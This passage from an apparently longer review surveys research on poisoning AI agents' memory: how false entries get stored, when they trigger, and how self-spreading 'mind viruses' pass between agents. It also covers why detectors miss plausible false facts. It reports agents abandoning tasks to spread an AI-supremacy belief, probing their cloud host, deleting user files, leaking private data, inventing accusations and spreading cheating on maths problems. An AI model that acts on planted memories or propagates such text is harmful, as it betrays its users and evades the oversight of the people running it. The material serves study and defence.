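The defence stopped the forgeries by giving each packet a unique identifier. A computer accepted a returning packet only if the packet had passed through it on the way out, and then deleted the identifier so that nobody could reuse it. The identifiers are a simple form of provenance, which the simulated ants lack because a mark on the ground carries no record of who left it.

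Identifiers do not help if the attacker alters a genuine packet. When the compromised computer reset the travel time in passing packets to zero, the slow route appeared to take 1.6 milliseconds, and all the data moved to it. Zhong and Evans proposed having each computer sign the time for its own link, which would show who supplied each time and prevent a dishonest computer from lying about any other link. A less demanding option was to time a test packet before switching to a new route, to check whether the reported time was right.

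### Dishonest members of robot swarms

Robot swarms face a similar problem, because robots often act on reports they cannot check themselves. Engineers call a robot Byzantine if it does not behave as intended, whether through a fault or malice. *Security Challenges for Swarm Robotics* (Higgins, Tomlinson and Martin, 2008) recommends that designers deal with security early, because adding it later can be expensive. *Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology* (Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo, 2018) shows that a swarm could identify and exclude Byzantine robots by using a blockchain, a shared ledger of which every robot keeps a copy and which no robot can alter alone.

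Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, tested this defence with up to 24 real robots and 120 simulated ones. The robots drove over a floor of black and white tiles and estimated what percentage was white. The correct figure was 25 per cent, but the Byzantine robots always reported 0. If 9 of 24 robots do this and the rest are exactly right, a plain average gives 15.6 per cent, an error of 9.4 percentage points. With the blockchain, the median error stayed below 2.2 points.

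Each report cost a robot 40 tokens. A program on the ledger refunded the tokens if the report was close enough to the swarm's current estimate, and otherwise divided them among the robots whose reports it had accepted. All robots also received a small allowance, at longer and longer intervals. Robots that kept sending bad reports ran out of tokens and could no longer influence the estimate. The system also penalised some honest robots. In one run, two of them sent inaccurate estimates before they had seen much of the floor, and earned far fewer tokens than the others from then on.

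The ledger shows only which robot sent a report. To judge whether the report is true, the system relies on agreement among robots that have measured the same floor. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that cleverer robots could get around this check, that it fails if most of the swarm is Byzantine, and that they tested only swarms with fixed membership.

Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, simulated swarms that robots could join at any time, and found that the check could fail in two ways. First, because every robot could see the ledger's rules, a malicious one could report a figure 9 points below the swarm's average, just inside the cut-off of 10, and gradually pull the estimate down. Second, when half of the first eight robots were malicious, they pulled the estimate towards zero, and the check then rejected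 correct reports from honest newcomers as outliers.

Zakir and colleagues replaced the fixed check with a vote. Each robot applied its own test, hidden from the others, and listed the robots it suspected. The swarm expelled any robot that appeared on at least half of the lists. Newcomers could vote only after contributing a set number of valid estimates. In one experiment, 12 honest robots faced malicious newcomers, and two more arrived each time the swarm expelled a robot. When newcomers had to contribute ten estimates, malicious robots' share of the swarm rose as high as 80 per cent but fell below a third after the arrivals stopped. When newcomers had to contribute only one, malicious robots soon gained votes and expelled honest ones, and their share reached 100 per cent.

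Even with the longer probation, the swarms expelled some honest robots. The test looked for groups of robots sending nearly identical estimates, which can be a sign of collusion. But honest robots measuring the same floor also come to agree, so measuring more accurately could make them look more suspicious.

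## How does a false entry get into an AI agent's memory and change what it does later?

In *Hacking the Colony*, the attackers lay false pheromone directly on the ground, where other ants detect it. An attacker usually cannot write directly to an AI agent's memory, so the agent or its software has to store the false entry for them. The attack succeeds only if the agent reads the false content, stores some version of it, retrieves that version during a later task, and acts on it.

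*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes an assistant that handles its user's email. An attacker sends a message claiming that a colleague's address has changed, and the assistant saves the new address. When the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it looks up the saved address and sends the email to the attacker. This attacker only had to send a message, but two earlier attacks needed more access. In AgentPoison (2024), the attacker altered the memory directly, and in MINJA (2025), the attacker could talk to the agent as a user.

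Torres and colleagues tested attacks delivered by message on five agent designs and four language models. On average, the agents stored the false content about 98 per cent of the time. The activation rate, which measures how often an agent later retrieves the content and acts on it, averaged about 60 per cent. Storage was probably easier because many such agents save something from every interaction.

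### Memory from one session to the next

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe the process with two equations. The agent works through a series of sessions, one task in each, and begins every session with a fresh context window. First, the memory system looks for stored material that bears on the user's request:

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

When the session is over, the system updates the memory:

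M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

The symbols mean:

- x_t: the user's request in session t
- M_{t−1} and M_t: the contents of the memory before and after session t, starting from an empty memory, M_0
- ρ (rho): the retrieval method
- c_t: the stored text that ρ returns, which the software places next to the request
- τ_t (tau): the record of session t, including the request, the agent's actions, what its tools returned, and its final answer
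- U: the update method, which may copy the record, summarise it, extract facts from it or link it to older entries

In the online shop described earlier, Monday's session is τ_1, which includes the delivery company's manual. The notes file at the end of that day is M_1. On Tuesday the software loads the whole file, so ρ returns everything and c_2 contains the note about 100 requests a minute. If an attacker had put a false limit in the manual, τ_1 would have included it and U could have copied it into M_1. The note would then have stayed wrong even if someone had corrected the manual on Monday night.

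Yang and colleagues added the attacker's text to one tool result in one session, t₀. That text can enter the memory at M_{t₀} and reappear from session t₀ + 1 onwards. Because they added it nowhere else, any effect it has on later sessions must come through the memory.

### How false content becomes a stored entry

The update method U covers several ways of writing to memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four, which it calls write channels. In the most direct, the agent reads an instruction to save a piece of information and follows it. In the second, the agent has standing instructions to save anything useful, and the model judges what qualifies. In the third, compaction, the model summarizes a long or finished conversation. Some agents also have a fourth channel, through which they turn the steps of a completed task into a procedure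 for similar tasks.

All four are vulnerable because the model receives trusted and untrusted text together, and typically nothing checks an entry between the decision to save it and the saving. Dash and colleagues tested six kinds of attack on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, using 3,240 cases. In each case, the agent came across false content during an ordinary task. The researchers then checked whether it had stored the content, and in a new session they gave it a related request to see whether the entry affected its behaviour. They reported the second rate only for entries that the agent had stored. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that changed the later session:

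| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: stored and changed later session | HERMES: stored | HERMES: stored and changed later session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction to save | 18.3% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| Instruction that waits for a common reply from the user | 67.9% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| Repetition, so that the summary includes the claim | 45.1% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 59.5% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27.2% |
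| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| Task that produces a harmful procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 36.0% |

A plausible false fact is the closest of the six to chemical mimicry, because it contains no instruction and looks like the ordinary information an agent is supposed to save. OpenClaw stored such facts less often than any of the other five, while HERMES stored almost two thirds of them. Evidently, a false fact that looks plausible can still fail to get into memory if the agent saves little of what it reads.

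HERMES has a looser policy than OpenClaw on what to save, and it condenses its memory sooner. It also loads a snapshot of its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves entries only when the model calls a search tool. This helps explain why a stored entry was far more likely to affect HERMES. Both agents ran the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference must come from the surrounding software. Other models might give different rates.

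### From storage to action

To find out what happens after an agent stores a false entry, Yang and colleagues built 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and the chat program Slack. In 93 sequences, every task came from the same area. Another 31 mixed the areas, and the last 31 repeated the mixed sequences with a memory already full of old conversations. Each run contained one poisoned tool result, normally in the first session. The attacker's goals included a small bank transfer and a recommendation for a particular hotel.

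The team compared five memory systems, using the model GPT-5.6-Luna. A-MEM keeps linked notes on past sessions. Graphiti stores sessions but returns short facts about how people and things are related. Mem0 extracts and stores facts. Memora also extracts facts but links them to fuller records. Letta has searchable stores and a small core memory that is always in the agent's context.

In the single-area sequences, four of the systems stored some version of the poison in about 98 or 99 per cent of runs, and Mem0 did so in 61 per cent. To find how often it then affected a later task, multiply two rates:

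share of later tasks affected = share in which the memory returned the poison × share of those in which the agent acted on it

For A-MEM, this is 89.84% × 23.39%, or about 21%. The retrieval rate already includes runs in which the system stored nothing, so the formula does not multiply by the storage rate as well. The formula assumes that agents pursue the attacker's goal only when the memory has returned the poisoned entry, and it reproduces the reported result for all five systems.

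The team then had another language model rewrite the poison to make it more effective. This model received a description of the memory system and tried out its versions on a separate set of practice tasks. After each trial, it received feedback on where the attack had failed. The table gives the results for the original and rewritten text:

| Memory system | Returned the poison | Agent acted on it once returned | Later tasks affected |
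|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8% → 93.4% | 23.4% → 47.1% | 21.0% → 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 33.4% → 30.6% | 23.2% → 30.4% | 7.8% → 9.3% |
| Letta | 64.9% → 72.2% | 23.6% → 64.1% | 15.3% → 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 56.7% → 71.7% | 13.9% → 29.3% | 7.9% → 21.0% |
| Memora | 86.2% → 92.8% | 23.7% → 32.1% | 20.4% → 29.8% |

With the original text, the agent acted on the poison at almost the same rate in every system except Mem0, so the differences among the other four came mainly from retrieval. Graphiti returned the poison least often. In one banking run that the team inspected, Graphiti had stored the poison word for word but left it out of the facts it returned, which shows that an entry can remain intact in memory without affecting what the agent does.

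Rewriting the poisoned entry mainly made the agent more likely to act on it. With A-MEM, which already returned the entry for nine tasks in ten, the agent became twice as likely to do so. With Letta, the share of cases in which the agent acted on the entry rose from 24 to 64 per cent. Mem0 also stored the rewritten version more often, in 77 per cent of runs.

Whether an agent acts on poisoned text also depends on the model. When the team gave the same rewritten text to GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta returned it for every later task, but the agent acted on it in only 15 per cent of them. With GPT-5.4-mini, Graphiti returned the poisoned text for 38 per cent of later tasks, and the agent acted on it in fewer than 1 per cent of those.

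The share of tasks affected also doesn't show how the effects were spread across runs. With the original text, A-MEM had at least one affected task in 46 per cent of runs, and 21 per cent of all later tasks were affected. For Letta, the figures were 17 and 15 per cent. An agent using Letta was therefore less likely to be affected, but when it was, the effect seems to have reached nearly every later task. This would make sense if the poison had reached the core memory, which the agent sees in every session.

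### Why a full memory weakens the effect

Most memory systems return only a limited number of entries, so a false entry has to compete with genuine ones. Suppose a system returns the five entries closest in meaning to the request, and a false entry ranks third. If the user's older conversations add three closer matches, the false entry drops to sixth and the agent doesn't see it.

Yang and colleagues tested this by loading an average of 48 harmless conversations into the memory before the mixed sequences. These crowded out the poison, and the share of later tasks for which A-MEM returned it fell from 70 to 38 per cent. Once the poison was in its context, the agent acted on it about 12 per cent of the time, with or without the added conversations. The share of tasks affected therefore fell from 8.2 to 4.7 per cent. Memora showed the same pattern.

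In Letta, the share of later tasks affected fell from 14 per cent to none. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing entries influenced what Letta moved into its core memory, so the poison rarely got there. But a full memory does not reliably protect an agent, since with Memora the poison still affected at least one later task in 45 per cent of runs.

Poisoning a sequence halfway through, when the memory already held entries from earlier tasks, gave similarly mixed results. With the rewritten text on single-area sequences, the share of later tasks affected fell from 46 to 7 per cent for Letta and from 44 to 32 per cent for A-MEM, but rose from 21 to 25 per cent for Mem0.

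An attacker can also improve a false entry's ranking by wording it to resemble the requests it is meant to influence. The entry may have no effect until the user makes such a request.

### Entries that wait for the right request

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, call this delayed attack "sleeper memory poisoning". A document or web page leads an assistant to save a false memory about its user, such as a preference for a certain brand. The memory has no effect until a later conversation makes it relevant. By then, the document or page is no longer in the context.

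The team tested 700 combinations of documents and false memories on six models. Some of the false memories were about the user's preferences or how the assistant should behave in conversation, and others were meant to make the assistant take actions. When the models controlled their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8 per cent of the first kind and 91.5 per cent of the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2 per cent of the first and 6.5 per cent of the second.

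The next test began with the false memories already in place, so that models which rarely stored them could be compared with the rest. In new conversations, half of the requests were related to the false memory and half were not. The ranges below cover the six models. The last column comes from a separate calculation of how often the whole attack worked, including the storage stage:

| False memory | Later request | Retrieved | Affected the assistant once retrieved | Whole attack succeeded |
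|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences and behaviour | Related | 90–95% | 42–85% | 41–74% |
| Preferences and behaviour | Unrelated | 3–8% | 0–6% | 0–1% |
| Actions | Related | 94–98% | 60–89% | 3–66% |
| Actions | Unrelated | 13–18% | 6–17% | 0–5% |

A false memory can thus go unnoticed through many unrelated conversations and still be very likely to affect the one it was written for. The results from MemoryDojo's mixed sequences also support this. With A-MEM, the poison affected 22 per cent of later tasks in its own area but less than 4 per cent of those in other areas.

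Claude Sonnet 4.6's main protection was that it rarely stored false memories. Once a false memory about actions was in its context, the model acted on it in 60 per cent of related tasks.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of the attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. The team had picked attacks that already worked in the laboratory, so these numbers show that the attacks also work on real products, but they don't measure how often a typical attack would succeed.

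### When a coding agent notices the entry but leaves it there

Coding agents often keep their memory in text files in the user's workspace. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) struggled to get Claude Code or Codex to overwrite these files by showing the agents outside content. This contrasts with the high storage rates for personal assistants, perhaps because coding agents treat the files as more privileged than ordinary notes. The team explored this step only briefly, then planted false entries directly in the files to see what the agents would do with them.

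One entry was an instruction to write code that would expose the user's private key. Another was to install an outdated software package with known security flaws, and a third was to recommend a certain credit card. The researchers tested each entry ten times on each of four models. Claude Opus 4.7 never exposed the key or recommended the card, but it installed the package in nine trials. GPT-5.5 also never exposed the key, but it installed the package in eight trials and recommended the card in all ten.

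Ten trials give only a rough estimate. A model that exposed the key 25 per cent of the time would have about a 6 per cent chance of never exposing it in ten trials. The three entries were also in different files, so the results do not show which kind of goal is easiest to achieve.

The team then repeated some attacks after a session on something else. In every trial, Opus 4.7 refused both times to expose the key, but it always left the entry in the file. When it recognised the credit-card entry as an attack, it usually warned the user and offered to delete the entry, but did not delete it. A weaker model that opened the same workspace later could still follow the entry.

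Claude Haiku 4.5 exposed the key in six of ten first sessions and all ten second sessions. The first session had left the harmful code in the project, and the agent was then less cautious about adding more. GPT-5.2 never installed the outdated package, but it still treated the requirement as genuine. In one case, it copied the requirement into the most trusted file in the workspace and told the user to install the package.

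Newer coding agents have similar problems. Santos de Moura and Güler (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, planted insecure coding advice in memory files, then gave Claude Code and OpenCode 36 programming tasks. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages. OpenCode mentioned it almost exclusively in its reasoning, not in the message the developer reads. Agents that flagged the file as an attack still sometimes wrote vulnerable code.

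### Companies that plant recommendations

Businesses already try to influence what assistants remember. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that its security researchers had reviewed AI-related links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 different attempts to plant promotional memories. The attempts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All 31 were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Some tools for creating such links are freely available.

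The links were typically behind a button that offered to summarise a web page. Clicking it opened the user's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company, for example as a trusted source. Even an assistant that ignored every instruction on web pages could obey this one, because the text arrives as if the user had typed it.

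Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many changed an assistant's memory. How well the attempts worked varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft's researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The report is therefore good evidence that people are attempting memory poisoning outside the laboratory, but not of how much harm it does.

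### One agent's memory and a common store

Most of these experiments tested a memory that served one agent or one user. Yang and colleagues used a single agent in each run, and Dash and colleagues excluded memories shared by several users. A coding project's memory file may guide many developers' agents, but none of the experiments above tested a team of agents writing to it together.

A false entry could do much more harm in a shared store than in one agent's own memory. If the entry affects 21 per cent of later tasks, one agent that does 20 tasks will go wrong in about four, and five agents that each do 20 will go wrong in about 21 in total. This estimate assumes that all five agents consult the store and that the rate stays the same. But five agents would also write more genuine entries, which could make the false one less likely to be retrieved.

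A false entry in shared memory may not reach another agent. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports an experiment without poisoning, in which agents could help one another by leaving entries in a shared store. With GPT-6 Astra, an entry passed from one agent to another in all 50 trials. After a change to one sentence about the store, this happened in one trial out of 50. With Claude Sonnet 5, it happened in two out of 50 even with the original wording. Most of the time, the other agent had not written anything.

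*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that corrupt content can spread through a shared store faster than checks on individual agents can contain it, because every agent trusts the store. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) likewise argues that one poisoned message in a shared history affects every agent that reads it. Both claims are reasoned from how the systems work, not measured. There is some evidence on the storage stage, as *SMSR* (2026) cites a success rate of about 98 per cent for the MINJA attack in getting false entries into the memory of agents with several users.

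*Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller effect on a team's work. Ten agents running GPT-4.1-mini scheduled meetings by posting messages on shared blackboards. Without an attack, they scored an average of 81.8 out of 100 for how well the schedule suited everyone. With one hostile agent the score was 81.7, and after three rounds of poisoned messages it was 79.1. The paper describes these drops as not significant, which fits the scores better than its claim elsewhere that a single hostile agent can misalign the whole system. However, the team's average could hide a bad result for one agent, and the agents did not depend entirely on the blackboards because each had its own list of preferred times.

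In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), six agents in each scenario spent six rounds reading material and adding claims to a common store. Some of the material was false, though it came from scripted sources and not from an attacker. Another agent then answered a question using only the store. If the store contained a false claim and nothing that contradicted it, this agent repeated the claim 97 to 99 per cent of the time in all four model families tested.

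When the agents could add claims without restriction, the false answer came up in 32 to 47 per cent of all scenarios. The rate was this low partly because only 50 to 63 per cent of the stores ended up containing a false claim. The agent answering the question also had no way to check a claim against its source, so the near-certain repetition in this experiment may not apply to agents that can and do look up the original.

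## Does a false entry spread from one agent to another?

A false entry in a shared store can reach every agent that looks it up. When agents keep separate memories, one agent has to pass the entry to another. Termite workers tend the fungal balls in their egg pile but cannot make more of them. By contrast, an AI agent can copy a false entry into a message, and the agent that receives it can save the entry and send it on.

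Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, measured how far this kind of spread can go. They call an idea or goal a "mind virus" if it leads agents that adopt it to pass it on. Most false entries don't do this. For instance, the wrong request limit in the online shop would not prompt an agent to tell others.

### Six agents on one project

In one setting, six agents each ran for 30 turns. Five were ordinary coding agents that took tasks from a common queue, shared a workspace and could message one another. Each also had a private memory file. The sixth had instructions to hold a certain belief and spread it, and could only send messages.

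Two of the beliefs, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were harmless. The other two were that AI should dominate humans and that one country should dominate the world. The team tested the last belief with China, Germany and the United States. A language model rewrote the sixth agent's instructions over several generations, and the team kept the versions that spread best. The results therefore show what carefully tuned text can do.

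At the end of a run, each ordinary agent received a notice that its context was about to disappear and had one last turn to write in its memory file. Another model then scored the file from 0 to 3. An agent counted as infected only if its file scored 3, which meant the agent clearly advocated the belief itself. Retelling a story about whales, for instance, scored 1. The team also tried scoring the agents' messages, but found this unreliable because agents sometimes played along without adopting the belief.

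The harmless beliefs spread among almost all the models tested. The belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. In one Gemini run, the agents abandoned their tasks and wrote scripts to keep the message in place. Agents often discussed converting or "purging" colleagues that had not joined. More serious actions were rare, but in one trial out of 20, an agent probed the cloud service that hosted it.

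Infection also depended on which agents could message each other. It was common when the sixth agent could message all the others, and much rarer when it could message only one, which then had to pass the belief to the rest. The team had tuned the instructions for the first arrangement, which may exaggerate the difference. Much of the spread in that arrangement came directly from the sixth agent, so the result is only weak evidence that a belief can travel through several agents in turn.

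### Agents that keep only their files

The other setting tested longer chains. Two agents with separate files exchanged messages for ten turns each. The software then wiped their contexts, so anything an infected agent passed on to the new, clean agents it met in its next session had to come from its files.

Every agent had a memory file and a file called SOUL.md, an arrangement copied from OpenClaw. The agent can edit SOUL.md, and the software inserts its contents into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every call. An agent counted as infected if another model found that its files contained both the virus's content and directions likely to make the agent spread it in its next session.

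Four of the viruses in this setting each contained a different instruction for agents to carry out: to create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, to secretly alter a tool that programmers use to save their work, to delete the user's files, or to run an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The infection rate dropped slightly at the second hop, then stayed roughly constant.

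Haiku agents never spread a harmful ideology in either setting, but they did delete personal files when the virus text described this as routine tidying. Harmful content evidently spreads less well when the model can recognise it as harmful. An attempt to make a secret-stealing virus failed on Haiku but had some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

Resistance also varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even the first agent, which already had the virus in its SOUL.md, refused to spread it and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant. GPT-5.4 had rejected AI supremacy but was about as susceptible to the action viruses as Haiku. The tests did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

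Where an agent stored the content made a large difference:

| Where the infected agent held the virus | Infected the next agent | Failed because the infected agent did not spread it | Failed because the next agent did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, planted in SOUL.md | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agents, in SOUL.md | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agents, in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

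Agents that had stored the virus outside SOUL.md often overlooked or ignored it when they started a new session. When they tried to pass it on, they succeeded about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for later agents that had it in SOUL.md. Most of the gap in spread therefore comes from infected agents not trying to pass the virus on. These figures are for the action viruses. A virus about AI welfare spread as well through ordinary files as through SOUL.md.

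Agents with an empty SOUL.md were more susceptible to the virus. Giving agents a coding task reduced the spread, mainly because infected agents worked on the task and failed to pass the virus on. Agents were also warier when the software described their conversations as part of a social network.

### How many meetings does it take?

Suppose each infected agent meets k clean agents, and each meeting transmits the virus with probability p. The agent then infects kp others on average. Starting from one agent, the average number of new infections in round n is

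(kp)ⁿ

This grows only if kp is greater than 1, so each agent must have more than 1/p meetings.

Papadopoulos and colleagues illustrate their method with a diagram in which one meeting in six succeeds, or about 16 per cent. At that rate, an infected agent would need at least seven meetings (1/0.16 = 6.25) to infect more than one other agent on average. With seven meetings, kp is 1.12 and the tenth round produces about three new infections on average, compared with about 0.66 for six meetings, where kp is 0.96. Even with seven meetings, the virus could die out by chance, since the probability that the first agent infects nobody is 0.84⁷, or about 30 per cent.

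The measured rates for later agents were mostly higher than this. An infected agent needs two meetings at 55 per cent and six at 17 per cent. A mixed population would be harder to infect. If half the agents were as resistant as Sonnet 4.6, the 55 per cent rate would fall to 27.5 per cent and an infected agent would need four meetings.

The formula also assumes that infected agents keep meeting clean ones. As the virus becomes common, infected agents more often meet others that already have it, and growth slows. *Prompt Infection* (2024) reports this S-shaped pattern, called logistic growth, for self-copying prompts in simulated societies of agents.

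### How the message changes along the way

A virus can keep spreading after it has lost the content its maker cared about. To study this, Papadopoulos and colleagues ran the ideological viruses through chains of up to ten hops. They counted an agent as infected if its files would keep a message spreading, even if the message had changed. Separately, they asked infected agents questions designed to bring out the original belief.

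Most of the texts tuned for the six-agent project did badly here. The AI supremacy and German dominance texts failed to infect even the first new agent, and the whale text rarely lasted more than a few hops. The other three survived all ten hops, but the agents showed little of the original belief, and less as the chain went on.

The team then tuned new texts for the chain, and many of these also drifted. A message about AI rights lost its position on rights and kept only the idea of a chain of minds that take one another seriously. A message about American dominance turned into a remark about the agents' dependence on Linux computers. Each agent reworded the message before passing it on, often making it more acceptable to the next agent. The messages also blended with the default instructions in SOUL.md to be helpful and resourceful.

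The texts that kept their content usually told agents to copy them word for word. The team compares them to a quine, a computer program that prints its own source code. Exact copying prevents the changes that build up when each agent rewords the version it received. Gemini 3 Flash often agreed to replace its SOUL.md with the text, while Haiku was more reluctant and tended to pass it on in separate files.

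Even these texts sometimes changed. In runs of 20 hops, all four action viruses survived to the end. Changes to two of them mostly died out, but the cryptocurrency and installation viruses accumulated changes, and some of the altered versions infected more agents than the originals. One successful change named an agent as the source of the text, and another added a growing list of the agents that had passed it on. This suggests that a harmful entry can be more persuasive when it includes a record of where it came from, although the team did not test each change separately.

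The ideological texts did not read much like ordinary notes. Whatever belief they carried, they were full of talk about resonance, networks of nodes and survival after memory loss. Much of this probably came from the model that wrote them, since themes of consciousness or persistence appeared in 99 per cent of the tuned texts but also in 96 per cent of texts the model wrote from the same instructions without any selection. The harmful ideologies generally spread less well when the team removed such themes. These viruses persuade their hosts, unlike a parasite that avoids attention by carrying the colony's odour.

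### Why a short warning worked

The team tested a defence by adding a paragraph to the default SOUL.md. The paragraph warned agents that self-spreading ideas were circulating and told them to refuse any request to do something and pass it on. None of the action viruses spread among agents with this warning. Some of these agents persuaded their infected partners to remove the virus from their own files.

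The team then tried to defeat the warning by tuning new texts against it. After 15 generations and more than 150 texts, none had spread beyond one hop among Haiku agents. In a few cases the target carried out the action but refused to pass the text on. The only re-tuned cryptocurrency virus that infected another agent did so about 5 per cent of the time. Even if that rate had held, each infected agent would have needed at least 21 meetings for the virus to grow.

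The warning was probably so effective because it described the one feature that every successful virus needed, a clear instruction to pass the message on. Without that instruction, agents stopped spreading the message. But a wrong request limit contains no such instruction, so there is little reason to expect the same warning to stop an agent from believing it or mentioning it to another agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues also acknowledge that a more sophisticated attack might get an agent to ignore the warning.

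An influence can also spread without a visible message, which would leave an agent looking for suspicious requests little to notice. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) biased one agent towards a concept by giving it text with no apparent connection to that concept. The bias spread through a network of six agents, growing weaker but not disappearing.

### Attempts on a social network for agents

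Moltbook is a social network whose members are AI agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched a collection of its posts up to 18 March 2026 for mind viruses. They removed one large spam campaign, which left about 700,000 posts, and used keywords to narrow these to about 35,000. A language model classified around 2,000 of them, by some 400 authors, as attempts to spread something like a mind virus. The team then looked for other posts that shared these posts' links or unusual names, or had similar wording.

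They found several attempts but no clear case of sustained spread between agents. In the most prominent attempt, posts asked agents to write in a particular forum and to include the same invitation in everything they posted. Seven accounts that posted in step produced most of the activity. A few other agents joined in, but they stopped when those seven did. The invitation apparently spread by one hop at most.

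A mock religion called Crustafarianism spread slightly more. Activity by other agents continued for a while after its main promoter slowed down. The religion's installation command also overwrote an agent's SOUL.md file, but fewer than ten posts by other agents repeated the command. Some of the interest may have come from human owners who had read about the religion elsewhere.

The search began with keywords for explicit requests to spread a message, so it could have missed a false claim that agents repeated without being asked. But the team's experiments on a local copy of Moltbook also suggest that spread there is difficult. Agents were suspicious of posts, and those that became infected wrote diluted versions that infected no other agents. The team had some success only with an installation script that overwrote SOUL.md directly. With Gemini 3 Flash, posts promoting this script infected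 the next agent about 60 per cent of the time, but the team did not test whether the infection spread beyond that agent.

### Live networks and spontaneous caution

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports that spread was much easier on an internal platform where more than 100 agents had been active for weeks. Each agent represented a person, and the agents could post in a forum, trade and send private messages. The researchers sent one agent a message asking it to hand over its owner's private data and forward the request. All six agents in the test group received the message and complied. It then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits.

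The agents ran GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5, but the report does not identify which models forwarded the message. The omission matters because Microsoft Research had earlier found GPT-4o vulnerable to prompt injection in a simulated marketplace, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune.

Another test is closer to poisoning a shared store. The attacker got one agent to falsely claim in the forum that a second agent was behaving suspiciously, and prompted a few others to support the claim. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented further evidence. One agent that objected received more downvotes than upvotes. The agents' responses made the false claim more visible and apparently better supported, so it did not need to contain instructions for copying itself.

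Rewording weakened the ideologies in the chain experiments, but it can also help an attacker. In a third test, the attacker asked an agent to find out about another agent's owner under the pretext of helping a newcomer. The agent wrote its own, more convincing request, which contained no trace of the attacker, and obtained medical and other personal details.

A few agents on the platform became cautious without being specifically told to look for attacks. One began posting warnings about suspicious content, although its system prompt told it only to protect its owner's private data. Another wrote a manifesto on privacy that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Caution can therefore spread through the same channels as a false claim. But Microsoft Research did not compare the platform with one that lacked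 the manifesto, so it is unclear how much protection the manifesto gave.

Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another in a two-week trial in February 2026, and agents shared defamatory claims. In the trial, reported in *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own computers, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them. The agents ran Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. The trial was designed to find weaknesses, not to measure how common they were, and humans prompted most of the agents' actions. It confirms that such spread can happen outside a simulation, but gives no rate to compare with those from the chain experiments.

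Bad practices can spread among agents even when nobody plants them. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), Google DeepMind set 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to work on mathematics problems. Some learned to cheat, and the cheating suddenly spread to others. Other agents tried to stop it but lacked the tools.

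## Can defenders tell poisoned entries from honest ones?

To remove or ignore a poisoned entry, a defender must first tell it apart from honest ones. The evidence may be in the entry's wording, its disagreement with other entries, its writer's past behaviour, the timing of the write, or the source of its content. A defence can miss poisoned entries or reject honest ones, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate.

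### Inspecting the text

The most direct defence is a program that reads each entry and rejects anything that looks malicious. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors on their memory-poisoning cases and on harmless text. Some of the attacks had a visible marker, such as a command to remember something, but others, such as plausible false facts, had none.

| Detector | Caught, with marker | Caught, without marker | Harmless text flagged |
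|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| CommandSans | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PromptArmor | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |

PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as a guard, did best, but it missed more than half of the attacks without a marker. DataFilter flagged harmless text more often than poisoned text. Retraining PIGuard on memory poisoning raised its detection of unmarked attacks to about 47 per cent, but it then caught slightly fewer marked attacks and gave more false alarms. Adapting PromptArmor did not help. Dash and colleagues conclude that existing prompt-injection defences miss much memory poisoning because they look for commands, and a false fact need not contain one. A prompt that warns agents to watch for suspicious requests can miss false facts for the same reason.

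Torres and colleagues found an even larger gap. Their version of PromptArmor caught 85 per cent of attacks written as commands, but only 6 per cent of those written as descriptions or polite requests.

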